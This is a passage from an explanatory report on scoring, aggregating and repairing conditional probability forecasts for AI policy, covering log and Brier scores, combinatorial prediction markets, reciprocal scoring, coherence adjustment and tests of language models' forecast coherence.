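Averaging scores can also undermine a proper scoring rule. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 who wants to improve it should answer only questions whose true probability is below 10% or above 90%, even if she knows the exact probability of the others. She would skip the declaration pair, on which a perfectly informed forecaster expects a score of 0.154. Questions about how politicians would respond to a shock also tend to have middling probabilities, so ranking by average Brier score would discourage good forecasters from answering them. Metaculus now adds up Peer scores across a tournament and counts a skipped question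 as zero, so forecasters who expect to beat the others have a reason to answer.

### Why log scores add up

A tree of if-then questions produces several scores for each forecaster, and someone has to combine them. Log scores can simply be added. Suppose the declaration and the law both happen. The expert gave the declaration 0.4 and the law, given the declaration, 0.5, so by the product rule she gave this future 0.2. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

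ln 0.4 + ln 0.5 = −0.916 − 0.693 = −1.609 = ln 0.2

The same holds in the other futures. If a law passes without a declaration, her two scores are ln 0.6 and ln 0.1, which add up to ln 0.06. Her total always equals the score she would get on one question listing all four futures, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.06 and 0.54. A yes-or-no question about whether both events happen wouldn't always match her total, because it would give her the same score, ln 0.8, in each of the other three futures.

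Brier scores don't have this chain property. A researcher could ask about the declaration first and then the law, or the reverse. The expert's beliefs are the same either way. If asked about the law first, she would answer 0.26 for the law, 0.77 for a declaration given a law, and 0.27 for a declaration given no law.

| What happens | Total log score, either order | Total Brier score, declaration first | Total Brier score, law first |
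|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and law | −1.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Declaration, no law | −1.61 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| No declaration, law | −2.81 | 0.97 | 1.14 |
| No declaration, no law | −0.62 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

Two experts with identical beliefs would therefore get different Brier totals if they answered the questions in different orders. Adding steps can also change the Brier total. Suppose a designer splits the step from declaration to law in two, and the expert gives 0.8 to a committee approving the bill and 0.625 to the bill becoming law if the committee approves it. If the bill becomes law, her log total is still −1.609, but her Brier total falls from 0.61 to 0.54.

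Anyone comparing forecasters who answered differently shaped trees should therefore use log scores, and compare the trees only on futures that both describe. Log scores have their usual drawback here, because in a ten-step tree, a single step at which the forecaster gave 0.1% to what happened would dominate her total.

### Six useful answers out of sixty

Called-off scoring encourages forecasters to report what they believe, but it leaves most of the answers that planners care about ungraded. If conditions come true one time in ten, 60 conditional pairs will give about six graded "yes" branches and 54 graded "no" branches. There is about a 5% chance of getting two or fewer graded "yes" branches.

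Six outcomes are too few to show much about calibration. Suppose forecasters gave each of six policy responses a 50% chance, while the true chance was 25%. At least three of the six would still happen about 17% of the time, and the forecasters would look well calibrated or even too cautious. A platform that posted one pair a week would need more than eleven years to get sixty graded "yes" branches. Each pair yields only one graded branch, so no pair can show whether forecasters were right about the difference between its two forecasts, which is their estimate of how much a declaration matters.

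Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) was an attempt to collect many such forecasts. It ran from 18 October 2023 to 31 December 2024 and added one new pair a week. Metaculus planned about sixty pairs, and the Cup's page lists 50 questions. Metaculus promised to name its first champion of conditional forecasting at the end, but it doesn't appear to have published an analysis of the forecasts' accuracy. If one condition in ten came true, about five "yes" branches would have been graded. That might be enough to name a champion, since the "no" branches count as well, but it wouldn't show whether anyone can predict what follows a rare event.

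### One market for every combination

Metaculus collects the forecasts for A, for B and for each half of the pair separately, so the community's forecasts can be inconsistent with each other. The economist Robin Hanson designed a market that keeps them consistent, described in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007). It starts from a single public forecast that anyone may change. Once the outcomes are known, a trader receives the log score of her forecast minus the log score of the forecast she replaced. A constant, *b*, converts points into money.

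Suppose the market's probabilities match the expert's hundred futures, but a trader who knows Congress well thinks a declaration would give the law a 0.7 chance instead of 0.5. With *b* at $100, her trade looks like this.

| Future | Price before | Price after | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and law | 0.20 | 0.28 | +$34 |
| Declaration, no law | 0.20 | 0.12 | −$51 |
| No declaration, law | 0.06 | 0.06 | $0 |
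| No declaration, no law | 0.54 | 0.54 | $0 |

P(A) is still 0.4 after the trade, and P(B) has risen from 0.26 to 0.34, as the total probability rule requires. The market's software stores one price for each of the four futures and calculates every other price from them, so the prices are always coherent. The bookmaker's three trades against the expert wouldn't work here, because the joint ticket and its copy would always cost the same.

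The trader knows about Congress and has taken no risk on whether a declaration comes, so her trade shouldn't change P(A), the market's probability of a declaration. Hanson proved that when there are at least three possible futures, only the logarithmic rule guarantees that P(A) stays the same. If the market used Brier scores, the same kind of bet would lower the price of a declaration from 0.400 to about 0.385.

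Allowing bets on combinations also doesn't raise the sponsor's maximum loss. If the market starts with all futures equally likely, the sponsor can lose at most *b* times the natural logarithm of the number of futures. With four futures and *b* at $100, that is $139, the same as its maximum loss on two separate yes-or-no markets. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* points out that *b* also sets what information is worth to a trader. A trader who learned before everyone else whether there would be a declaration could expect to earn about $10 by trading on the law, which is the value of information from the tree study expressed in dollars.

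Computation is difficult because a hundred yes-or-no questions have 2 to the power of 100 possible combinations, about a million trillion trillion, and no computer can store a price for each. Hanson notes that in the worst case, nobody knows a fast method for updating the prices. Rounding can also cause errors in the calculated probabilities, and *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) considers how to keep such errors from turning the market into a money pump for its traders.

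Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is to store only the direct links between questions and compute the rest from them. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) describes how this worked in DAGGRE, a market on world events funded by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. This method keeps prices exact, but according to Hanson's *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2013), DAGGRE traders could change P(B given A) only if the network grouped A and B closely together. The other approach is to accept some inconsistency and keep correcting it. *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections* (Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues, 2013) describes WiseQ, whose software detected contradictions between prices and made trades to remove them.

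| Trial | Subject | Scale | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGGRE, 2011–2013 | World events | About 100 questions at a time, 300 users a month | Exactly coherent |
| WiseQ, autumn 2012 | US elections | 437 traders, 3,137 trades | Approximately coherent |
| SciCast, DAGGRE's successor | Science and technology | About 800 questions, over 10,000 users | Exactly coherent |

These trials show that the software works and people will use it. SciCast's users mostly played for points, but Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that small payments for activity produced dramatic spikes in trading, while badges and thank-you notes did little. The project was on hiatus by January 2016, after it lost its main IARPA funding, according to Wikipedia's article *SciCast*.

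There is less evidence on accuracy. Hanson (2008), in *Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, says that laboratory experiments confirmed it, and Dudík and colleagues judge that WiseQ, which covered elections, did well overall. But elections are a favourable case, since nearly every contest settles on the same night. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared Hanson's market with an ordinary auction market, using over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. Hanson's was more accurate, especially on questions with few traders. This is encouraging for AI policy, where most questions would have few traders, but the study tested simple questions, not conditional ones.

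Coherent prices can also reflect nobody's judgment. WiseQ's traders bought 514 different bets, 261 of which had only one buyer, and millions of other possible bets had none. The software still has to quote prices for those, and for many pairs of events WiseQ began by assuming that the two were independent. If a market on the running example did the same, it would quote 0.26 for a law given a declaration, the same as for a law in general, until somebody traded. An official could mistake that price for traders' considered opinion that declarations don't influence Congress.

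### Questions that settle too late, or never

A question about whether a law will pass by the end of 2029 can resolve "yes" on any day, but "no" only at the deadline. Metaculus explains that a forecaster could exploit this by starting near 100%, when only a "yes" could end the question, and dropping later. It prevents this by assigning a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date. Anyone who grades a batch of policy forecasts halfway through faces the same bias. At the end of 2027, every settled question about a law by 2029 would have resolved "yes", so the forecasters who gave the highest probabilities would look best.

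Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by dividing strong forecasters into two teams and grading each person on how close she comes to the other team's median. If she believes the others are trying to find the truth, her best guess at their answer is her own best estimate. This has a large advantage over called-off scoring for if-then forecasts, because the organiser can grade both halves of a pair at once, whether or not the condition ever happens. If the expert gives a 0.5 probability of a law after a declaration and the other team's median is 0.35, her penalty is 0.0225 (0.15 squared), and she learns it the same week.

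In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast outcomes such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather about three and a half weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for accuracy, a second (the reciprocal group) for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group by lottery. The median errors, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group when the researchers graded the whole range of values each person gave instead of only the middle estimate.

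This is weaker support than it looks. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that participants were predicting the forecasts of a separate panel of proven forecasters, which makes the design closer to proxy scoring, where forecasts are scored against a good stand-in for the truth. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on real outcomes. In reciprocal scoring, the two teams predict each other's forecasts, and neither is rewarded based on real outcomes.

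A second study by the same researchers used reciprocal scoring as intended. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But their median forecast for that year without any new policy was 280,000 deaths, and the actual toll was just under 379,000. Two teams that read the same models can make the same mistake, and reciprocal scoring penalizes neither for it. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

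Private knowledge is another problem, because someone at a developer who knows that a declaration is coming next month gains nothing by using that knowledge if the other team doesn't have it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams, so that somebody on the other side probably knows too. If fifty people each have a 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. For secrets inside an AI company, each person's chance would be far below 10%, so large teams seem unlikely to solve the problem there.

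Reciprocal scoring can reward incoherence. The other team could be the three coherent forecasters whose medians were 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B given A, and 0.18 for both. To get a perfect score against them, a forecaster would have to report those same medians, which break the product rule. An organiser could avoid this by asking the teams only for P(A) and the two conditional probabilities, and calculating the joint probability from those.

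The other way to avoid a long wait is to ask about early signs of the distant event. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose clusters of short-run indicators, each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another. They would also pair every slow-to-resolve question with a reciprocal one that they can grade immediately. They propose this method without testing it, and they say the simplest clusters rely on informed observers' hunches about what the early signs are.

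The clearest attempt to use indicators for AI comes from the tree study. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues posted their question about human extinction on Metaculus, along with four of the most informative indicators and a conditional pair linking each indicator to extinction. The series closes in July 2100, and if humans go extinct, there may be nobody left to score the forecasts.

Log scores can at least be computed in stages. A forecaster's log score for a whole path through a tree is the sum of her scores at each branch, so her score for whether an indicator occurs is the first part of the total. In the running example, the expert would receive the part for the declaration by the start of 2029 and the part for the law up to a year later. With an indicator due by 2030 and an outcome due by 2100, the first part would show within a few years how well she predicts the indicator, but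 her estimate of how much the indicator raises the risk would stay unscored for another seventy years.

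## Can incoherent forecasts be repaired, and does repair make them more accurate?

An if-then forecast can take years to score, but the expert's answers of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 are visibly inconsistent on the day of the survey. An analyst who wants to use them has to decide which to change and by how much. The usual solution is coherence adjustment, which replaces the answers with the nearest set that satisfies the rules of probability.

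### The nearest coherent answers

"Nearest" needs a measure of distance, and the most common is the sum of the squared changes. If *x* is the new P(A) and *y* is the new P(B given A), the new joint probability has to be *xy*, so the analyst looks for the values that minimise

(*x* − 0.4)² + (*y* − 0.5)² + (*xy* − 0.3)²

The repaired probabilities are about 0.44 for a declaration, 0.53 for a law given a declaration, and 0.23 for both. The joint probability changes most because raising either of the other two by one percentage point raises their product by only about half a point.

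This method treats the three answers as equally reliable. If the analyst trusts one answer more than the others, she can multiply its squared change by a weight greater than one, so that the repair changes it less.

| Treatment | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Equal weights | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| P(A) counts ten times as much | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
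| P(B given A) counts ten times as much | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| P(A and B) counts ten times as much | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| P(A and B) ignored | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, give one case in which the weights have a clear meaning. If each estimate is the share of past cases in which something happened, and the distance measure is related to the log score, then each weight should be the number of cases behind the estimate. For AI policy, there is no record of past declarations to count, so the weights are a matter of judgement. The psychological evidence suggests giving the joint estimate less weight, or none, because people's joint estimates tend to be too high to be consistent with their other answers.

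The choice of distance measure matters less in this example. With a measure that matches the log score, the adjusted answers are 0.44, 0.54 and 0.24.

### What the guarantee covers

The accuracy argument for coherence is that every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a better total score however events turn out. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, showed that the nearest coherent set is one such alternative, provided that the distance measure matches the scoring rule, as squared distance matches the Brier score. Hess and Levine add that the score improves by at least the distance between the two sets.

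The theorem applies to events without an "if". Suppose the expert gives a probability of 0.4 to a declaration, 0.3 to a declaration with a law, and 0.3 to a declaration without one. The last two should add up to the first, but their sum is 0.2 too high. The nearest coherent set of probabilities spreads this excess evenly, raising the first to 0.467 and lowering the other two to 0.233 each.

| Total Brier penalty | Declaration and law | Declaration, no law | No declaration |
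|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.340 |
| Nearest coherent set | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0.327 |

Her total score improves by 0.013 whatever happens, which equals the squared distance between the two sets. But the guarantee covers only the total. If no declaration comes, her 0.467 for a declaration scores worse than her original 0.4, and a planner who uses only that number is worse off.

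The proof also requires the average of any two coherent sets of forecasts to be coherent. This always holds for forecasts of plain events, but it can fail when one of the forecasts is conditional, as it did for the averages of the three coherent forecasters. The theorem therefore does not cover the original 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and ordinary least squares can make them less accurate. The penalties below leave out the conditional forecast if there is no declaration.

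| Total penalty | Declaration and law | Declaration, no law | No declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.4, 0.5, 0.3) | 1.100 | 0.700 | 0.250 |
| Least squares (0.436, 0.530, 0.231) | 1.129 | 0.652 | 0.244 |
| Conditional weighted by P(A) (0.431, 0.559, 0.241) | 1.094 | 0.694 | 0.244 |

The least-squares repair scores worse than the expert's original answers if the declaration and the law both happen. It gives a change in the conditional forecast full weight, but the score counts that forecast only if there is a declaration. Multiplying the squared change by the new P(A), the repaired probability of a declaration, corrects this. The result is almost identical to the coherent forecasts in the earlier discussion of accuracy, which scored better than the expert's answers whatever happened.

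According to *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023), all bounded, continuous and strictly proper scoring rules classify the same conditional forecasts as coherent, so the choice among them doesn't affect whether a set of forecasts needs repair. It affects only which coherent set is nearest to an incoherent one.

### Repairing a whole panel

In 2006 Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi proposed applying the same idea to a group. Their Coherent Approximation Principle pools all the experts' estimates and finds the coherent set of estimates with the smallest total squared distance from them. If the experts are coherent and all answer the same questions about plain events, the result is the average of their estimates.

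*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) notes that averaging alone requires each expert to be coherent and to answer every question. Experts on AI policy often won't answer every question. Suppose a specialist in AI gives a declaration a 0.2 chance and declines to forecast what Congress will do, while a lobbyist gives a declaration followed by a law a 0.3 chance and answers nothing else. Neither has contradicted themselves, but their combined forecasts make a declaration followed by a law more likely than a declaration. The principle moves both numbers to 0.25.

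Repairing a large set of forecasts can take a lot of computation, because thirty yes-or-no events have about a billion possible combinations of outcomes. Osherson and Vardi's method took hours on panels of moderate size. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues split the problem into small groups of related questions, such as "A", "B" and "A and B". Their algorithm repairs one group at a time and cycles through them repeatedly, because repairing one group can make another incoherent. No complete cycle can worsen the total Brier score. The final forecasts are coherent within each group, though not necessarily across the whole set. The algorithm took about ten seconds on 1,598 forecasts.

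They tested it on five existing data sets. Each person had estimated the chances of 34 events, 24 of which combined two simpler events with "and" or "or". Lower Brier scores in the table mean more accurate forecasts.

| Subject | People | Original answers | Each person repaired | Simple average | Pooled and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
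| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball game 1 | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball game 2 | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston housing and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's answers separately cut the Brier score by 9% to 19%. The theorem guarantees some improvement here, so the experiment only measures how large it is. Pooling and repairing the answers beat simple averaging by 3% to 14%.

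These people were students, basketball fans and homeowners, and some were poor forecasters. Anyone who answered 50% to all 34 questions would have scored 0.25. The answers about share prices and the answers about Houston both scored worse than that, even after each person's answers were repaired. Experts who start out more accurate and more coherent would presumably gain less from repair.

A second measure gives a better idea of whether repair adds anything beyond what the theorem guarantees. It is the average probability people gave to events that happened minus the average they gave to events that didn't. Individual repair raised this difference in all five data sets, but pooling raised it further in only one.

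### Giving coherent people more weight

An analyst can also use incoherence to weight a panel's forecasts, by measuring how far each person's answers are from the nearest coherent set and giving less weight in the average to people whose answers are further away. One common formula sets the weight at *e* to the power of −*βd*, where *d* is the distance and *β* controls how severe the penalty is.

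The expert's answers are 0.083 from the nearest coherent set. Suppose a colleague gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.08, which are coherent. Weighting by coherence gives him a weight of 1 and her a weight of about 0.43 if *β* is 10. Averaging her repaired conditional of 0.53 with his conditional of 0.2 gives 0.37 with equal weights and 0.30 with the coherence weights. If *β* is 100, her weight is close to zero and the panel's answer is 0.2, even though his coherence doesn't show that he knows more about Congress than she does.

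The method therefore depends on coherent people being more accurate, and *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) provides evidence that they are. In its two experiments, 58 students judged four linked statements on each of 60 topics. For the first man on the moon, for example, the statements included that it was Neil Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was one or the other. Adjusting the answers and then weighting people by coherence improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

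Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed these data after repairing everyone's answers, to isolate the effect of the weights. In the best case, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4%. Weighting worked much better when the linked statements were far apart in the questionnaire. Students who saw them together could make their answers agree without knowing anything about the moon landings. When the statements were spread out, the students whose answers still agreed were mostly those who knew the facts. Weights based on a person's answers to other topics helped far less, and hardly at all when the linked statements appeared together.

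This explanation makes the result hard to apply to AI policy. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will answer 1, 0 and 1, which are coherent because they are correct. Nobody knows whether Congress will license frontier AI in 2029, so even the best-informed expert will have to give intermediate probabilities, and those can be incoherent as easily as anyone else's.

Collins and colleagues also tested conditional probabilities, which they believed nobody had repaired in this way. They used data from 2,858 people who had worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics in the question. Weighting cut the error by up to 38%, but in this task anyone who applied Bayes' rule correctly got answers that were both coherent and right. With the most severe weights, larger groups did slightly worse, because four participants had answered 0.5 to everything and the formula gave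 them a high weight for being coherent by accident.

Karvetski and colleagues call the habit of answering 0.5 to mean "I don't know" the "fifty-fifty blip". Whether coherence checks can detect it depends on the survey's questions. A respondent who answers 0.5 for A, for B and for both halves of the conditional pair satisfies the total probability rule. If the survey also asks for the probability that A and B both happen, another answer of 0.5 breaks the product rule, which requires 0.25.

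Fan, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments*, collected both real forecasts and judgments about events with known distributions. Repairing incoherent judgments improved accuracy in every case. Coherent people were also more accurate, but the gain from giving their answers more weight depended on the method and was smaller on questions unrelated to those used to set the weights. On this evidence, adjusting a panel's answers seems safer than reweighting its members.

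### Using the reasons behind the numbers

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, explain why adjustment alone often disappoints. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second outcome can't be likelier than the first, so the nearest coherent forecast is 45% for both. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both answers improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first answer was already right and the adjustment makes it worse. The total squared error still falls in the second case, from 0.04 to 0.025, as the theorem guarantees, but some of the error moves from the second answer to the first.

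The forecaster's reasons might show which of the two answers to trust, although the numbers alone don't. The researchers tested this on forecasts by language models, which can write out their reasons for every question.

1. For each question from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, a model wrote related questions. These were the opposite question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of progressively broader events.
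2. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, answered each question separately and explained its estimate.
3. A smaller model read all the questions in a group with their estimates and explanations, and revised each estimate.

The researchers trained the smaller model on questions with known outcomes, using a penalty with three roughly equal parts: the Brier score, violations of the rules of probability, and distance from the original estimate. They tested it on 1,587 questions published after its release and compared it with other methods and with versions that lacked one component.

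| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% |
| Full method without the penalty for incoherence | −9.7% |
| Ten runs of the same question instead of related ones | −8.9% |
| Simple average of ten runs, without the smaller model | −6.6% |
| Nearest coherent set | −2.8% |
| Full method without the explanations | −2.7% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers agree | +4.0% |

The full method also removed 83% to 90% of the incoherence, depending on the rule. Replacing the forecasts with the nearest coherent set removed all of it but improved accuracy much less. The theorem didn't guarantee even the 2.8% improvement, because the researchers scored only the original question in each group, and adjustment can shift error onto that question.

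Most of the gain in accuracy came from the explanations. Without them, the trained model did no better than plain adjustment. Removing either the penalty for incoherence or the related questions made no significant difference to accuracy, but it left the forecasts much less coherent. The results therefore don't show that coherence itself makes forecasts more accurate. Asking GPT-5.1 to satisfy the rules produced perfectly coherent forecasts, but they were less accurate than the originals.

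The method doesn't handle conditional questions. A designer could instead ask for the probabilities of the four futures in the running example, exactly one of which must happen, and then divide to get P(B given A). That would bring back the problems with division that appeared when people judged coloured shapes and future events. Human experts also rarely explain every number, although the IDEA protocol and the LEAP survey collect some explanations. If the expert supported her 0.5 with a page on committee politics and gave no explanation for her 0.3, an analyst would have good reason to give the 0.5 more weight.

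### Asking the expert again

The expert can also do the repair herself. Most of the surveys described earlier did some of this, by rejecting impossible answers, emailing people whose forecasts failed a check, or displaying the overall probability that their answers implied. A survey on the running example could show her this after she has answered all three questions:

"You gave a declaration a 40% chance, and a law a 50% chance if there is a declaration. These imply a 20% chance of both, but you answered 30%. You could make your answers consistent by changing the 30% to 20%, the 50% to 75%, or the 40% to 60%, or by changing more than one. Which is closest to what you think?"

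If the survey offered only the first option, most people would probably accept 20% without thinking, and their answer would only reflect the multiplication. With all three options, she has to consider whether she believes Congress would act three times out of four. She may also remember something she had left out, which a formula can't add.

Collins and colleagues' results make clear that once a survey's feedback helps everyone to be coherent, coherence no longer shows who knows the subject. A survey can give feedback and still use coherence to identify knowledgeable people if it spaces the questions out, records the first answers, and only then shows people what those answers imply. Comparing the first answers with the revised ones also shows how often people changed their joint estimate and how often their conditional one, which would be useful evidence for choosing weights in other surveys.

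Repairing forecasts afterwards is the only option for surveys that have already closed, such as the 2023 workshop. It also takes less effort and treats everyone the same way. But it can produce a forecast that nobody holds. The expert never said 0.44, 0.53 or 0.23, and she might reject all three.

### When repair hides a misread question

Adjustment assumes that the respondent understood the questions but answered them imprecisely. The colleague who shared the expert's beliefs but heard "if" as "and" misunderstood the question and gave a precise answer to the one they heard.

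| | P(A) | P(B given A) | P(A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he believes | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| What he answered | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nearest coherent set | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The repaired conditional is still less than half of what he believes, and the joint probability, which he had answered correctly, is now half what it should be. The repaired numbers are coherent, so nobody who sees only them will suspect a problem. The repeated 0.2 in his original answers was the only sign of the mistake. The right repair is to treat the 0.2 he gave as the conditional as a joint probability and divide it by 0.4, which recovers the 0.5.

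Repair can also make forecasts less accurate when a definition changes between questions, because the original answers may all be correct, and adjusting them would then introduce errors.

Analysts should look at the pattern of incoherence before adjusting the forecasts to remove it. Small, scattered discrepancies suggest noise, which adjustment handles well. If a third of the panel gives identical answers to the conditional and joint questions, or if the discrepancies are much larger for one pair of questions than for similar pairs, the wording is more likely the cause, and analysts should ask again with a clearer question.

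## Are language models' if-then forecasts coherent?

A survey of experts takes months to arrange and produces a handful of conditional estimates, while a language model can estimate the chance of a licensing law after a declaration, after a catastrophe and after an election within minutes. Abaluck's proposal would let automated forecasts like these trigger regulation. Researchers may have to wait years to score the forecasts, but they can check immediately whether the forecasts are consistent with one another.

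Models are easier to test than people in one respect, since a researcher can ask a model each question in a new session, where it can't see its earlier answers and make the new ones agree. An expert who has just answered 0.4 and 0.5 may remember both numbers and multiply them.

### Putting a price on a contradiction

Recent tests build on the method that Paleka and colleagues published in December 2024. The researchers took simple questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, and used a model to write others from news articles. Another model, GPT-4o, rated how much sense it would make to combine each pair of questions, and the researchers kept the highest-rated pairs. GPT-4o then wrote the combined questions, such as "given P, will Q happen?" and "will both P and Q happen?", and a further check rejected any whose wording didn't match the intended logic. Each forecasting model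 answered every question separately.

To measure how badly the answers break the product rule, Paleka and colleagues treat them as prices in a market of the kind Hanson designed, which pays traders by the log score. If a model gives *a* for P(A), *c* for P(B given A) and *j* for P(A and B), the profit a trader can guarantee herself, in dollars, is

−2 × ln(√(*a* × *c* × *j*) + √((1 − *a* × *c*) × (1 − *j*)))

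When *j* equals *a* × *c*, the two square roots add up to 1 and the profit is zero. For the expert's 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the square roots are 0.245 and 0.748, which add up to 0.993, so the profit is about 1.3 cents. The trader earns it by moving the three prices to 0.435, 0.567 and 0.247, which satisfy the product rule.

| Trader's gain in cents | Declaration and law | Declaration, no law | No declaration |
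|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, 0.40 to 0.435 | +8.38 | +8.38 | −6.00 |
| Law given declaration, 0.50 to 0.567 | +12.57 | −14.38 | 0 |
| Both, 0.30 to 0.247 | −19.60 | +7.35 | +7.35 |
| Total | +1.35 | +1.35 | +1.35 |

The bookmaker made ten cents from the same answers because he could trade whole tickets at fixed prices, but in this market the price rises as the trader buys.

Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as inconsistent if the profit is at least one cent, so the expert fails. She would have passed with any joint estimate from about 0.13 to 0.28 if her other two answers had stayed the same. The test is more lenient about rare events, which matters for AI policy. Suppose a model gives a 2% chance to a catastrophe, a 50% chance to a limit on computing power if the catastrophe happens, and a 3% chance to both together. The two together can't be more likely than the catastrophe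 alone, but the profit is only half a cent, so the model passes.

Andrews and Sarkar test a whole set of forecasts at once instead of one rule at a time. They use a linear program, a standard method for finding the best choice within fixed limits, to find the bets that give the largest guaranteed profit when the stakes add up to at most $1. If the expert gave 0.4 to a declaration, 0.3 to a declaration with a law and 0.3 to a declaration without one, the best bets would be to buy a third of a ticket on the first and sell a third of a ticket on each of the others. That earns 6.7 cents whatever happens. The profit also equals the largest change to any one forecast when the set is repaired in the way that keeps that largest change as small as possible. Here that repair is the same as the least-squares one, and moves each forecast by 0.067.

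### How often do models contradict themselves?

Paleka and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table shows how often two of these models failed the one-cent test.

| Rule | o1-mini, questions from platforms | o1-mini, questions from news | GPT-4o mini, questions from news |
|---|---|---|---|
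| Product rule | 41% | 66% | 88% |
| Product rule for a chain of three events | 30% | 54% | 85% |
| Total probability | 47% | 45% | 27% |
| Limits on a joint probability | 24% | 23% | 20% |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 58% | 52% | 43% |
| Same answer to a reworded question | 56% | 53% | 27% |

GPT-4o mini and the reasoning model o1-mini both broke the product rule much more often than they broke the looser limits on a joint probability. o1-mini did worse than the simpler GPT-4o mini on reworded questions, giving noticeably different answers more than half the time.

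In September 2026 Andrews and Sarkar reported results for 15 newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. In each of 100 cases, the models saw a stock's last 60 daily returns and answered 14 questions about the chance that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges or some combination of them. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Both figures are far larger than rounding could explain.

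These questions covered single and combined events but not one event given another. The closest recent test of if-then estimates is Potash's *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tested whether seven models obey the total probability rule. In one of its invented cases, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Some sources are careful and usually right, while others are careless. One source, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that the plant will stay open, and its past record is on file. The correct answers are related in the same way as those in the running example.

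| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Is the Gazette a careful source? | 0.258 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 0.374 |
| Will the plant close? | 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307 |

Potash asked for each number in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer to the last question with the answer its other numbers implied. He measured the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a given difference counts for more when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. In the running example, the expert's conditional pair implies a 26% chance of a law. If she directly answered 30%, the gap would be 0.2.

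He also asked some questions in three different wordings to test whether the gaps between a model's answers were only random variation, which averaging several answers would mostly remove. The table shows both measures, and the third column shows how an average gap would change an implied 26%.

| Model | Average gap | 26% could become | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
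| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 28% | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 28% | 0.00 (may be zero) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 29% | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 30% | 0.21 (may be zero) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 31% | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 31% | 0.11 (may be zero) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 34% | 0.35 | 1,100 |

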